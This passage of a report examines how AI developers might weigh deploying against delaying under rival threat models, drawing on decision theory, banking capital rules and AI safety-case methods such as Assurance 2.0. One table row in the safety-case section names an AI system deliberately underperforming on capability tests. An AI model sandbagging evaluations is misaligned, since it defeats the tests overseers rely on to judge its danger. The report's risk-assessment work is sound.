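The function φ rises more and more slowly, so a gain under one model doesn't fully offset an equal loss under another. A simple version for risks is to raise each model's risk to a power k, take the weighted average of the results, and then take the kth root. If k is 1, this is the same as ordinary weighted averaging.

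| k | Adjusted risk of deploying | Adjusted risk of delaying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00057 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.0008 |
| 10 | 0.0040 | 0.0008 |
| Infinite (maxmin) | 0.005 | 0.0008 |

The developer switches to delaying at a k of about 1.2, so even a slight aversion to ambiguity is enough to change the decision. The smooth rule is useful because it separates what people believe, which is in the weights, from how they feel about ambiguity, which is in φ. Two people who disagree can find out which of these they disagree about, but they have to specify both.

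Leonid Hurwicz proposed a cruder compromise in 1951, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases and ignores everything between them. The fictional developer would delay if it gave the worst case more than about 16% of the weight. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) proposes a stricter version that ranks one action above another only if it is better in both cases. That version can't rank deploying against delaying, because deploying is better in the best case but worse in the worst case.

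The last of the five rules is minimax regret. Leonard Savage suggested it in 1951 because he thought that looking only at worst cases was too pessimistic, according to Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. For risks, it works like this:

regret = risk of the chosen action − lowest risk available under the same model

The rule is to choose the action whose largest regret is smallest. If the developer deploys, it has no regret under the first two models and a regret of 0.0042 under the shared-weakness model. If it delays, its regret is at most 0.00079, so it should delay.

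Maxmin and minimax regret agree here, but they often don't. Suppose an old drug cures exactly 50% of patients and a new one cures somewhere between 40% and 90%. Maxmin favors the old drug, because 50% is better than 40%. Minimax regret favors the new one, because choosing the old drug could mean giving up 40 percentage points, while choosing the new one could mean giving up only 10. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) describes a more extreme case, in which a planner knows how well people do under an existing policy and how many would prefer a new one. Maxmin favors the existing policy however the vote goes, because votes alone can't rule out that the losers would lose more than the winners gain. Minimax regret can favor the new policy if enough people want it. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), the minimax approach, usually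 applied to regret, is the most widely used in theoretical work on choosing policies.

Minimax regret can also lead to a mixture of actions. In the example of the two drugs, 80% of patients would get the new drug and the rest would get the old one, a split Manski defends as a way to diversify. If the fictional system's risk grew in proportion to its number of customers, the same calculation would lead the developer to deploy to about 16% of them. Proportional risk is a doubtful assumption for misuse, because a single malicious customer may be enough to cause the catastrophe.

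### A fourth model reverses the answer

So far, the rules that guard against bad models have all favored delaying, at least when they include the shared-weakness model. Now suppose somebody proposes a fourth threat model, which gets a weight of 1%, with the other weights scaled down to make room for it. In this model, if the developer waits, a reckless competitor takes its place in the market and the yearly risk is 0.01. If the developer deploys, the competitor stays out and the yearly risk is 0.001.

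| Rule | Deploy / delay, three models | Choice | Deploy / delay, four models | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.00057 / 0.0008 | Deploy | 0.00058 / 0.00089 | Deploy |
| Maxmin | 0.005 / 0.0008 | Delay | 0.005 / 0.01 | Deploy |
| Penalized worst case, λ = 0.5 | 0.016 / 0.0025 | Delay | 0.016 / 0.031 | Deploy |
| Smooth rule, k = 2 | 0.0016 / 0.0008 | Delay | 0.0016 / 0.0013 | Delay |
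| Minimax regret | 0.0042 / 0.00079 | Delay | 0.0042 / 0.009 | Deploy |

Maxmin, the penalized worst case and minimax regret all switch to deploying. Robust rules therefore don't always favor holding back, because they guard against the worst models on the list, and those may be models in which waiting is dangerous.

These three rules don't use weights, so they would switch even if everybody thought the fourth model had a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The smooth rule would switch only if the fourth model's weight were above about 1.9%. A developer that wants to release a system can therefore get maxmin to recommend it by inventing a sufficiently alarming competitor. A critic can then reverse the recommendation by proposing a model in which deploying carries a risk of 0.02.

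Dominitz and Manski agree that the chosen action can change markedly with the set of possibilities considered. They warn against a set so small that it reflects unfounded certainty and one so large that it ignores credible information. But they admit that asking for a "realistic" set doesn't settle which possibilities to include, because "realistic" is also vague.

With the fourth model included, each action exceeds the tolerance of 0.001 under at least one model, but all five rules still choose one of the two. A developer with a firm tolerance should look for a third option, such as improving its safeguards enough to rule out the shared weakness.

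### A regret rule for climate policy

Climate economists have the same problem on a larger scale. They compare policies using models that weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming, and those models disagree widely. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, combined published assumptions about economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming into 100 different model structures. They then took three steps:

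1. They found the best path for emissions under each structure, which gave them 100 candidate policies.
2. They ran every policy under every structure, 10,000 combinations in all.
3. They calculated the regret in each combination and chose the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

The regret policy reaches full decarbonization in 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the policy that maximizes average welfare with every structure given the same probability. It also limits peak warming to between 1.8°C and 2.6°C, depending on the structure, while peaks across the full set of combinations reach as high as 5°C.

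The cuts are faster because, in the models, emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon causes about four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little. The largest regret is about fifteen times as high. Most of the worst cases come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

The thirty-year gap may overstate the effect of switching rules. Rennels and colleagues also looked for the policy with the lowest average regret, and it too reached full decarbonization in 2050. A policy's average regret is the average of the best achievable results minus the policy's own average result, so minimizing average regret is the same rule as maximizing average welfare if the weights and the measure of welfare are the same. The two policies should then have been similar, but they were nearly thirty years apart. Some of the gap may come from the study's design,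 because the welfare-maximizing policy came from a separate optimization, not from the 100 candidates.

The study also leaves out climate tipping points and policymakers' ability to learn as they go. Few published models of the cost of cutting emissions were available. This gap resembles the missing fourth model in the fictional case, because adding models in which rapid cuts are very expensive would increase the regret from cutting too fast.

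### Changes of mind and unwanted information

The best-known objections to ambiguity-averse rules concern decisions made in stages. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use an urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the others are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. Someone who follows maxmin can bet $10 on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow". The first bet has a known two-in-three chance of winning, while the second's chance could be as low as one in three, so they choose the first.

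Then they learn that the ball isn't yellow. Their bet is now a bet on red, which might have no chance of winning, whereas black still has a chance of at least one in three. If they update every distribution in their set in the usual way, they will want to switch to black. If they had paid a small fee to get the first bet, they would end up with the second bet minus the fee. Whatever the color of the ball, this is worse than taking the second bet for free at the start. Someone who foresaw this would pay not to find out whether the ball was yellow.

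The fictional developer could have a similar problem. Suppose it knows that its system's yearly risk is 0.0007, so it prefers deploying to delaying. A new test will produce an alert half the time, but nobody knows whether an alert indicates danger or safety. With or without an alert, the risk after the test could be anything from 0 to 0.0014. Maxmin would then favor delaying after either result, so a developer that expected this would rather not run the test. A developer that used averaging could run the test and ignore the result until it learned what alerts meant.

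People can avoid such reversals by sticking to their original plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that they may then be influenced by money they have already spent. Suppose that someone can pay to win an extra $10 if the ball is yellow, and that they must bet on red or black if it isn't. Under maxmin, they should pay if the price is $3 and plan to bet on red, but if the price is $4, they should not pay and should plan to bet on black. If the ball isn't yellow, they face the same choice in both cases, except that in the first they have already spent $3 that they can't get back.

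One defense of ambiguity aversion, discussed in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020), is that consistency over time is compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity doesn't affect. If new information makes a bet more ambiguous, changing one's mind may be reasonable. This is a fair reply to the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't help the person who has paid a fee and ended up worse off for certain.

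Infra-Bayesianism, a version of maxmin developed for AI safety, offers a more practical repair. After an observation, an infra-Bayesian agent still counts what its plan would have earned in the cases that the observation ruled out. In the test example, a developer that saw an alert would add the risk that its plan carried in the no-alert case. Each case contributes half of its risk to the total, and the two halves always add up to 0.0007, so the developer would still deploy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple working agent built on this principle. In an environment with unknown probabilities, the agent had lower worst-case regret than the standard agents in the comparison.

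The repair makes the developer's decision after an alert depend partly on what would have happened without one. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that outcomes already ruled out should not influence a decision. This drawback seems small for a developer that can publish its plan before testing begins, since regulators would want it to follow the plan anyway.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein don't apply their criticism to minimax regret, but it has a separate problem: adding an option nobody chooses can change the ranking of the others. Suppose the fictional developer could also cancel the system, with a yearly risk of 0.00001 if the shared-weakness model is right and 0.02 otherwise. Nobody would cancel, but the option raises the regret from delaying under the shared-weakness model from 0 to 0.00079. This increase doesn't change the decision here, but it could with other numbers.

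### Does a careful prior make these rules unnecessary?

Bayesians consider these methods a mistake. In their view, a developer worried about a shared weakness should give more weight to the model that includes it and then average as usual. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn out of a habit of suspicion, which makes sense in ordinary life because whoever offers a bet may have arranged the odds. The habit leads them astray in the experiment, where nobody is manipulating the urn.

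On this view, some pessimism about AI safeguards is reasonable, because attackers look for the flaw that defeats all of them. But that pessimism belongs in the probabilities assigned to the threat models, where others can see and dispute it. A critic can test a developer's estimate that there is a 20% chance of a shared weakness. If the developer instead delays because of maxmin, critics learn only that it considers such a weakness possible.

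This is a strong argument when the weights have some basis. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) calls maxmin "intentionally ultra-conservative" and says that Bayesian choice may be compelling given a credible prior. For AI catastrophes, the main difficulty is finding such a prior. Al-Najjar and Weinstein themselves granted in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes beliefs reasonable.

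Averaging can also go badly wrong if the true model isn't among those considered. Aryal and colleagues warn that Bayesian agents in this position can become confidently wrong. Suppose the fictional developer had never thought of a shared weakness. It would estimate the average risk of deploying at 0.00008, and each year without a catastrophe would lower that estimate slightly, even if the true risk were 0.005. But maxmin would do little better, because its worst case would be the main model's 0.0001.

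Hansen and Sargent's rule is a partial exception because, like the ball around the main model, it can allow for a shared weakness that nobody has proposed, but not for a pathway that has zero probability under every listed model. Manski says that decision theory doesn't address possibilities missing from the list.

Averaging seems the best starting point for choosing between deploying and delaying, provided that the developer publishes the weight it gives each model and the values at which its decision would change. The developer and its critics then only need to agree on whether the probability of a shared weakness is above 15%, as with the break-even chance that a safety argument is unsound. If they can't agree, the joint test of all four safeguards is likely to help more than arguing about which rule to use.

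## Capital reserves, multipliers and their record in banking

Banks have to trade before everyone agrees on the right model, so they hold capital, the owners' money that takes the first losses, in case the model they use is wrong. Since the late 1990s, international rules have set how much capital banks must hold when they use their own trading models, so there is a long record of how well this works.

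### Value at risk and the 1996 rule

Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with some small probability over a given period. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $10 million at the 99% level, the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in 100, but the figure doesn't measure how large those losses would be.

In the 1990s, banks wanted to calculate their required capital with their own models. They argued that these were far more accurate than the regulators' standard method, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation. The Committee agreed to let them, but added a safety factor. Barrieu and Scandolo give the formula:

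required capital = the larger of (latest value at risk) and (multiplier × average value at risk over the past 60 days)

Value at risk here covers a ten-day period at the 99% level. The multiplier is at least 3, so the multiplied average is normally the larger figure. A bank whose value at risk averages $10 million must hold at least $30 million in capital.

The multiplier rises if the model does badly in backtesting, which means comparing past forecasts with what happened. Under the Basle Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996), a bank counts the exceptions over the last 250 trading days, which are days when it lost more than its one-day value at risk. An accurate model has 2.5 exceptions on average.

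| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if the true rate is 1% of days | Chance if the true rate is 3% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.4 | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.5 | 2.7% | 13.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.3% | 14.0% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | Under 0.1% | 22.1% |

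The Committee used graded penalties because no single cutoff would catch most bad models without rejecting many good ones. A rule that rejected models with five or more exceptions would exclude 10.8% of accurate models and still accept 43.9% of those that produce exceptions at twice the intended rate.

The increases are meant to bring a faulty model roughly back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the bank's figure covers only 98% of days. For a normal distribution, the 99% point is about 1.14 times the 98% point, so the multiplier of 3 rises by 14%, or about 0.4. In the yellow zone, the increase applies unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, it is almost automatic, though the Committee allowed a narrow exemption for sudden market-wide shifts, in which ten exceptions may all have the same cause.

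### Where the number 3 comes from

People used to regard the factor of 3 as a somewhat arbitrary political compromise, according to Danielsson, Hartmann and de Vries (1998), in *The Cost of Conservatism*. In 1997 Gerhard Stahl offered a mathematical justification. It starts from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite standard deviation σ. If gains and losses average zero, then

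P(gain or loss of at least kσ) ≤ 1/k²

If the distribution is also symmetric, losses account for half of this probability:

P(loss of at least kσ) ≤ 1/(2k²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.01 gives k² = 50, so k is 7.07. The 99% value at risk can't be more than 7.07 standard deviations, whatever the shape of the distribution. A bank that assumes a normal distribution will put it at 2.33 standard deviations, and 7.07 / 2.33 is about 3. Multiplying by 3 therefore covers the worst error the bank could make about the shape, provided that it has the standard deviation right. (Stahl had a separate argument to allow for changes in the standard deviation.)

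The multiplier depends on what is assumed about the distribution. Without symmetry, Barrieu and Scandolo give a limit of 10 standard deviations, which raises the ratio to about 4.3. Mercadier and Strobel (2021) show in *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications* that if the distribution has a single peak, the limit is 6.59 standard deviations and the ratio is 2.83. In more than ten million comparisons using the daily returns of 1,748 firms, they never found an observed value at risk above this limit. But they took the standard deviation from the same days as the losses, so the comparisons don't show that last year's standard deviation will hold next year.

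Danielsson, Hartmann and de Vries thought a minimum multiplier of 3 was too high, because Chebyshev's inequality allows for very strange distributions and statisticians know a good deal about how market returns behave. They also pointed out that banks had little reason to develop an excellent model, since even that could not get them a multiplier below 3. They wanted a lower minimum and larger penalties for bad models.

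For AI risk, 3 is probably far too low. Stahl's calculation applies to a loss that a bank should exceed one time in 100, and the same calculation gives much larger multipliers for rarer losses:

| Probability of a larger loss | Limit for a symmetric distribution | Normal distribution | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.07σ | 2.33σ | 3.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22.4σ | 3.09σ | 7.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 70.7σ | 3.72σ | 19 |
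| 1 in a million | 707σ | 4.75σ | 149 |

Models based on the normal distribution get worse further into the tail. In tests on random portfolios of US stocks, Danielsson, Hartmann and de Vries found that such a model had 1.63 times the expected number of exceptions at the 99% level and about seven times the expected number at the 99.95% level.

The argument can't be used to estimate the risk of a yes-or-no catastrophe. The variance of such an event is p(1 − p), where p is its probability, so anyone who knew the variance would already know the risk.

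### A reserve based on rival models

Some banks also keep what they call model reserves. If the profit on a trade seems to depend heavily on which model the bank used, the bank waits before recording it. Kerkhof, Melenberg and Schumacher (2002), in *Model Risk and Regulatory Capital*, proposed a formula for the size of such a reserve:

model reserve = highest risk over a set of plausible models − risk under the main model

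They divided the reserve into a part for estimation error, where the bank has the right family of models but the wrong parameters, and a part for misspecification, where the family itself is wrong. They tried this on daily data for the S&P 500 from 1981 to 2001 and for the pound-dollar exchange rate from 1986 to 2001. At the 99% level, losses should exceed value at risk on 1% of days.

| Value at risk based on | Days exceeded, S&P 500 | Days exceeded, pound and dollar |
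|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Normal distribution, with a reserve for estimation error | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Observed distribution, with the full reserve | 1.0% | 0.6% |

Allowing for wrong parameters wasn't enough for the share index, and most of the model risk came from misspecification. Multipliers of 2 for the share index and 1.6 for the exchange rate covered both parameter error and misspecification with 95% confidence. *Model risk and capital reserves* (2010), a later version of the paper, found that the two kinds of error together explained about half of the multiplier that regulators required.

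In the fictional case, the highest risk in the model set is 0.005 and the stated risk is 0.0001, so the model reserve is 0.0049. Adding the reserve to the stated risk gives 0.005, far over the system's tolerance of 0.001. With a multiplier of 4, the highest that the 1996 rule could impose, the risk would be only 0.0004 and the system would pass. *The impact of model risk on capital reserves*, which Stahl later co-wrote with Bertram and Sibbertsen, found that a constant multiplier and a direct measure of model risk can also lead to remarkably different reserves for banks.

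### What replaced the 1996 rule

In 2009, the Basel Committee added a second charge based on "stressed" value at risk, which banks calculate using data from a 12-month period of severe financial stress. Mercadier and Strobel give the formula, which applies a separate multiplier of at least 3 to each charge. Basel III made expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk, the main measure. The Committee had proposed calculating it as the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes. Expected shortfall reflects how bad the worst losses are, while value at risk reflects only how often they occur.

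Backtesting is still in use. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, in a version effective from January 2022, applies it to individual trading desks. *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, in the Saudi central bank's rulebook, sorts bank-wide results into three zones.

### Models that agree until a crisis

In *Model Risk of Risk Models*, Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014) measured how far standard models disagree. For every trading day from 1974 to 2012, they calculated value at risk with the six methods they considered most common in the industry, giving each method the previous 1,000 days of data, and divided the highest result by the lowest. A ratio of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

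For the S&P 500, the ratio of the highest to the lowest of the six estimates averaged 1.76. It peaked at only 2.0 to 2.2 in the recessions of 1980, 1981, 1990 and 2001, but reached 4.73 in the 1998 financial crisis, 6.74 in the 2007–2009 crisis and 9.52 in the 1987 crash. If a bank had used the lowest estimate, a multiplier of 3 would have been more than enough to match the highest on an average day. At the worst point of the 1987 crash, the multiplied figure would still have been less than a third of the highest estimate.

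None of the methods always gave the highest or lowest estimate, so a regulator couldn't have just picked the most cautious one. Danielsson and colleagues suggest that the methods agree in calm periods because the industry adopted them for how they performed in those periods. A method that gave very different results might never have become standard. Threat models for AI could be selected in a similar way. If developers keep the ones that fit their records of minor incidents, those models will agree about minor incidents, but this is little reason to expect them to be right about a catastrophe.

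The reforms that the Basel Committee proposed in 2013 didn't necessarily help. When Danielsson and colleagues applied them, the average ratio for the S&P 500 rose to 2.63. Most of the increase came from the proposed use of overlapping ten-day periods, which counts each extreme day several times, and only a small part came from expected shortfall.

### Banks that understated their risk

A buffer proportional to a bank's own estimate gives the bank a reason to keep that estimate low. Backtesting is supposed to prevent this, but the largest penalty in the 1996 rule raises the multiplier only from 3 to 4. Suppose a bank's true value at risk is $10 million, so an honest report would require $30 million of capital. If it reports $5 million instead, and its losses follow a normal distribution, it will have about 30 exceptions a year, which puts it far into the red zone and raises its multiplier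 to 4. Its required capital still falls to $20 million. Any understatement of more than a quarter saves capital, unless the supervisor forbids the bank to use the model, which the rule allows in severe cases.

Danielsson and Zhou (2017) concluded that banks can easily understate value at risk on purpose without breaking any rules.

There is good evidence that banks have understated the risk in their lending. Germany introduced model-based capital rules for loans in stages, which let researchers compare loans under the old and new rules. Using data on individual loans, Behn, Haselmann and Vig found in *The limits of model-based regulation* that banks' internal estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. A group of loans with a predicted default rate of 1% would therefore have an actual rate of 1.5% to 2%. Loans made under the model-based rules also defaulted more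 often than loans under the old rules, although the model-based rules treated them as less risky.

Two other findings suggest that the underreporting was deliberate. The banks charged higher interest on these loans, as if they knew the loans were riskier. And according to the published version, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), the banks that had more to gain from underreporting did more of it.

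JPMorgan's loss in 2012 shows how a change of model can hide a growing risk. The bank lost more than $6.2 billion on credit derivatives after adopting a formula that understated the danger, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that a spreadsheet error contributed to the problem by lowering the value-at-risk estimate. The spreadsheet divided the difference between two rates by their sum instead of their average, as the modeler had intended, which halved every relative change it calculated.

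The bank's model review team called the manual spreadsheet process "error prone", according to ISG Research's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013), but the bank used the model anyway. The employee who ran the model reported to the person who had built it. The trades caused the loss. A correct model might not have stopped them, but it would have given managers a better chance to see the risk.

### Independent challenge and the end of SR 11-7

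The main US guidance on model risk was already in force when JPMorgan changed its model. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had issued it in April 2011, and it became known as SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve reference number. Its best-known principle, "effective challenge", was that competent people independent of a model's developers should look for the model's limitations and have enough authority to get it changed. According to the compliance blog RiskTemplate (2026), insurers, asset managers and financial technology companies also adopted the guidance because nothing else was as concrete.

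The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The new guidance, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarizes, covers many of the same topics, including validation and governance. But it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticize a bank for failing to follow it. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

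The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are novel and changing quickly. The agencies said they would ask for public comments on banks' use of such systems. An AI developer can still borrow the idea of effective challenge from SR 11-7, but it can't claim to be following current US banking guidance on AI.

### Counting exceptions when there are none

A bank gets a new test of its value at risk every trading day. An AI developer hopes never to see the event whose probability it is estimating. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe is p and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with such a record at 95% confidence satisfies

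(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n, or about 3/n. Medical researchers use the same bound for side effects that haven't appeared in a trial, as the blog post *Rule of three and the Chebyshev inequality* (2023) explains.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly risk at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, the fictional tolerance |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, the fictional stated risk |

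Combining ten developers' records over ten years would give 100 years of data, but only if their systems and safeguards were similar enough to share one probability. Even then, the bound would be 30 times the tolerance.

Backtesting is more practical for the parts of an estimate than for the whole. Suppose a developer says its filter misses 1% of dangerous requests. A tester could send 250 such requests and apply the Basel zones unchanged. Four or fewer misses would raise no concern, while ten or more would almost certainly mean the claim was false. The test requests would have to resemble real attacks and differ from one another, since 250 versions of one trick are closer to a single test.

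The most useful part of the Basel rule may be that everyone knows the consequences of a bad result before the test. An AI developer could make a similar commitment in advance. If a result fell in the yellow zone, it would raise its risk estimate by a set amount unless it could show that the estimate was sound. If a result fell in the red zone, it would withdraw the estimate.

### Buffers that can't absorb the loss

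A bank that holds $30 million and loses $20 million can pay what it owes and keep operating. An AI developer could set aside money to compensate the victims of a cyberattack, and the prospect of losing that money might make it more careful. But no sum can reverse a catastrophe that kills a large number of people.

A model reserve expressed as a probability doesn't absorb losses either. Adding 0.0049 to the fictional system's stated risk helps only if it leads the developer to delay the release or improve the safeguards. In this respect, the reserve is more like a safety margin on a capability test than a bank's capital.

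A buffer for AI risk also shouldn't be a multiple of the developer's own estimate. If the fictional developer claimed that each safeguard failed with probability 0.05 instead of 0.1, its stated risk would fall by a factor of 16, and so would a proportional buffer. A bank that understated its risk this much would soon have losses that exceeded its estimates, but the developer could go for centuries without a catastrophe to contradict its estimate.

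The reserve that Kerkhof and colleagues proposed reduces this incentive. The stated risk plus the reserve always equals the highest risk in the set, so if the set stays the same, lowering the stated risk increases the reserve by the same amount. The developer could still gain by leaving dangerous threat models out of the set, which is another reason to let critics nominate some of the threat models.

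*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes having developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with tolerances set in advance. For now, regulators would often have nothing to compare, because developers rarely publish probabilities of harm.

Independent challenge seems the easiest part of the banking rules to adopt, since it needs neither market prices nor a record of past losses. But JPMorgan used the model even though its reviewers had seen a weakness in it. So outside reviewers of an AI risk estimate will need the authority to delay a release until the developer has dealt with their objections.

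## Putting model uncertainty into a safety case

A safety case lays out every step behind a risk estimate, so outside reviewers can challenge the estimate more effectively. The threat models usually come near the top, so an error in one can undermine everything below it.

### Where the threat models sit

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) provides a template for an inability argument, which claims that an AI model, even without safeguards, isn't capable enough to cause serious cyber harm. Developers of the strongest systems may no longer be able to make this argument about hacking, since OpenAI said in 2026 that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. But other safety arguments can use the same structure, in which arguments link evidence to claims.

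The top claim about cyber harm is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template supports it in four steps:

1. It splits the top claim in two. One part is that the system wouldn't make attackers more effective at conventional cyberattacks. The other is that it poses no risk of novel ones, which don't resemble any known attack.
2. It splits the claim about conventional attacks into one claim for each threat model. A threat model here consists of an attacker, a type of attack and a target, such as a person without technical skills who looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
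3. For each threat model, the developer chooses test tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability, such as hacking puzzles, and sets a score that the system must not exceed.
4. The developer runs the tests and argues that the testers brought out everything the system could do.

Whenever a claim is split, somebody has to argue that the parts cover the whole. The template therefore includes completeness claims:

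| Completeness claim | Support in the template |
|---|---|
| The safety case covers every major area of risk, and the acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable one | Outside assessments and standard methods of hazard analysis |
| Conventional and novel attacks together include every cyberattack | True by definition |
| The chosen threat models cover the conventional attacks that matter | Threat modeling by outside authorities, or their review of the developer's own |
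| Tests miss abilities only because testers try too little or the system deliberately underperforms | None, as this is an assumption |

The third claim is the most vulnerable to a wrong threat model. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the "easiest" threat models, reasoning that a system that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with sophisticated ones. This works only if the tasks that are easy for people are also easy for AI. Goemans and colleagues also warn that governments may keep some attack methods secret, so a developer could miss a threat model that security agencies know well.

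Any attack that nobody has thought of counts as novel, so the second claim can't be false, but it gives less reassurance than it seems to. The evidence against novel attacks consists of monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. These measures amount to a promise that the developer will notice such attacks and react in time. The developer couldn't keep that promise for a model whose weights anyone can download. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases".

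### Confidence in seven parts

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett and colleagues, applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to this template. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) developed the method mainly for traditional systems such as flight controls, and describe it in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. Under this method, the developer first builds an argument in which each claim follows logically from the ones below it. Then people look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a step if true. Finally, somebody decides whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept.

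The argument in a safety case should be supported well enough that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby think this requires a "near-complete understanding" of how a system works and what its hazards are, which nobody has for a frontier AI model.

Once the argument is logically sound, the developer can give each part a probability and combine the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues did this for a small piece of the cyber case, the claim that a developer could detect a new type of attack and take its system offline within seven days. This allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down. Each of these three steps needs evidence and a reason to think the evidence is relevant, which makes six parts. The seventh is the claim that the steps follow one another without delay.

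Assurance 2.0 offers two rules for combining the probabilities p₁ to p₇:

product rule: confidence = p₁ × p₂ × ... × p₇

sum-of-doubts rule: confidence is at least 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + ... + (1 − p₇)]

With illustrative probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9, the product rule gives a confidence of 0.17. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives −0.5, which is treated as zero. For 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, each of the seven parts needs a probability of about 99.3% under either rule. The sum-of-doubts rule divides a total doubt of 5% equally among the parts, allowing 0.71% for each, and the product rule requires the seventh root of 0.95, or 0.9927. A safety case with 50 such parts would need about 99.9% for each.

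Only the product rule assumes that the parts are independent, although Barrett and colleagues write that both rules do. The sum-of-doubts rule gives a valid lower limit however the parts are related, because it is the lower Fréchet bound applied to claims instead of safeguards. A developer that doesn't know whether its claims share a weakness should therefore use the sum of doubts.

Under both rules, a more thorough case tends to get a lower total, because every extra claim that carries any doubt reduces it. Bloomfield and Rushby let analysts raise the total by hand to compensate, but the result is then partly a matter of taste. They advise using the results mainly for comparisons. In the seven-part example, better evidence about detecting attacks might raise the total from 0.17 to 0.25, while better evidence about shutting the system down might raise it only to 0.20. The developer would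 learn that it should probably work on detection first, even if it didn't believe any of the totals.

In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024), 13 of the 19 practitioners interviewed had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, and only one had a positive opinion.

### Looking for defeaters

A defeater can be a reason to think that a claim is false, that its evidence may be wrong, or that the evidence is sound but doesn't support the claim. Under Assurance 2.0, a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. The developer can disprove the defeater, change the system or the argument, or ask somebody to accept the doubt as a residual risk.

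Barrett and colleagues offer a checklist of 19 kinds of defeater in four groups. These are some of their examples:

| Group | What a developer might find |
|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | "Uplift" has a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than further down |
| Uncertainty about the future | An attacker uses AI tools that nobody else knows about |
| Incompleteness | Two safety cases rely on assumptions that contradict each other |
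| Cognitive bias | The developer chose an unusually hard test task, which made its system look less capable |

To counter the last kind of bias, the checklist suggests including at least one threat that nobody discusses in the literature. This is good advice, though a developer could follow it by including a threat it knows to be harmless.

People who build a safety case want it to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism: by the team, colleagues who didn't work on the case, and outsiders. They cite an external review of a missile defense system that found a risk of accidental launch. One person involved thought the reviewers found it partly because they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

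Counting resolved defeaters is a poor measure of progress. Diemert and colleagues describe a score equal to the number resolved out of the total. If the fictional developer resolved 19 trivial doubts and left the shared weakness open, it would score 19 out of 20. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an earlier paper on the method, ties confidence to the severity of the defeaters as well as their number.

### A panel of language models

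Someone also has to estimate how likely each defeater is to hold. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and gave them 40 expert roles, such as economist and policy analyst. Each copy estimated a probability, received a summary of the panel's answers and estimated again. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points.

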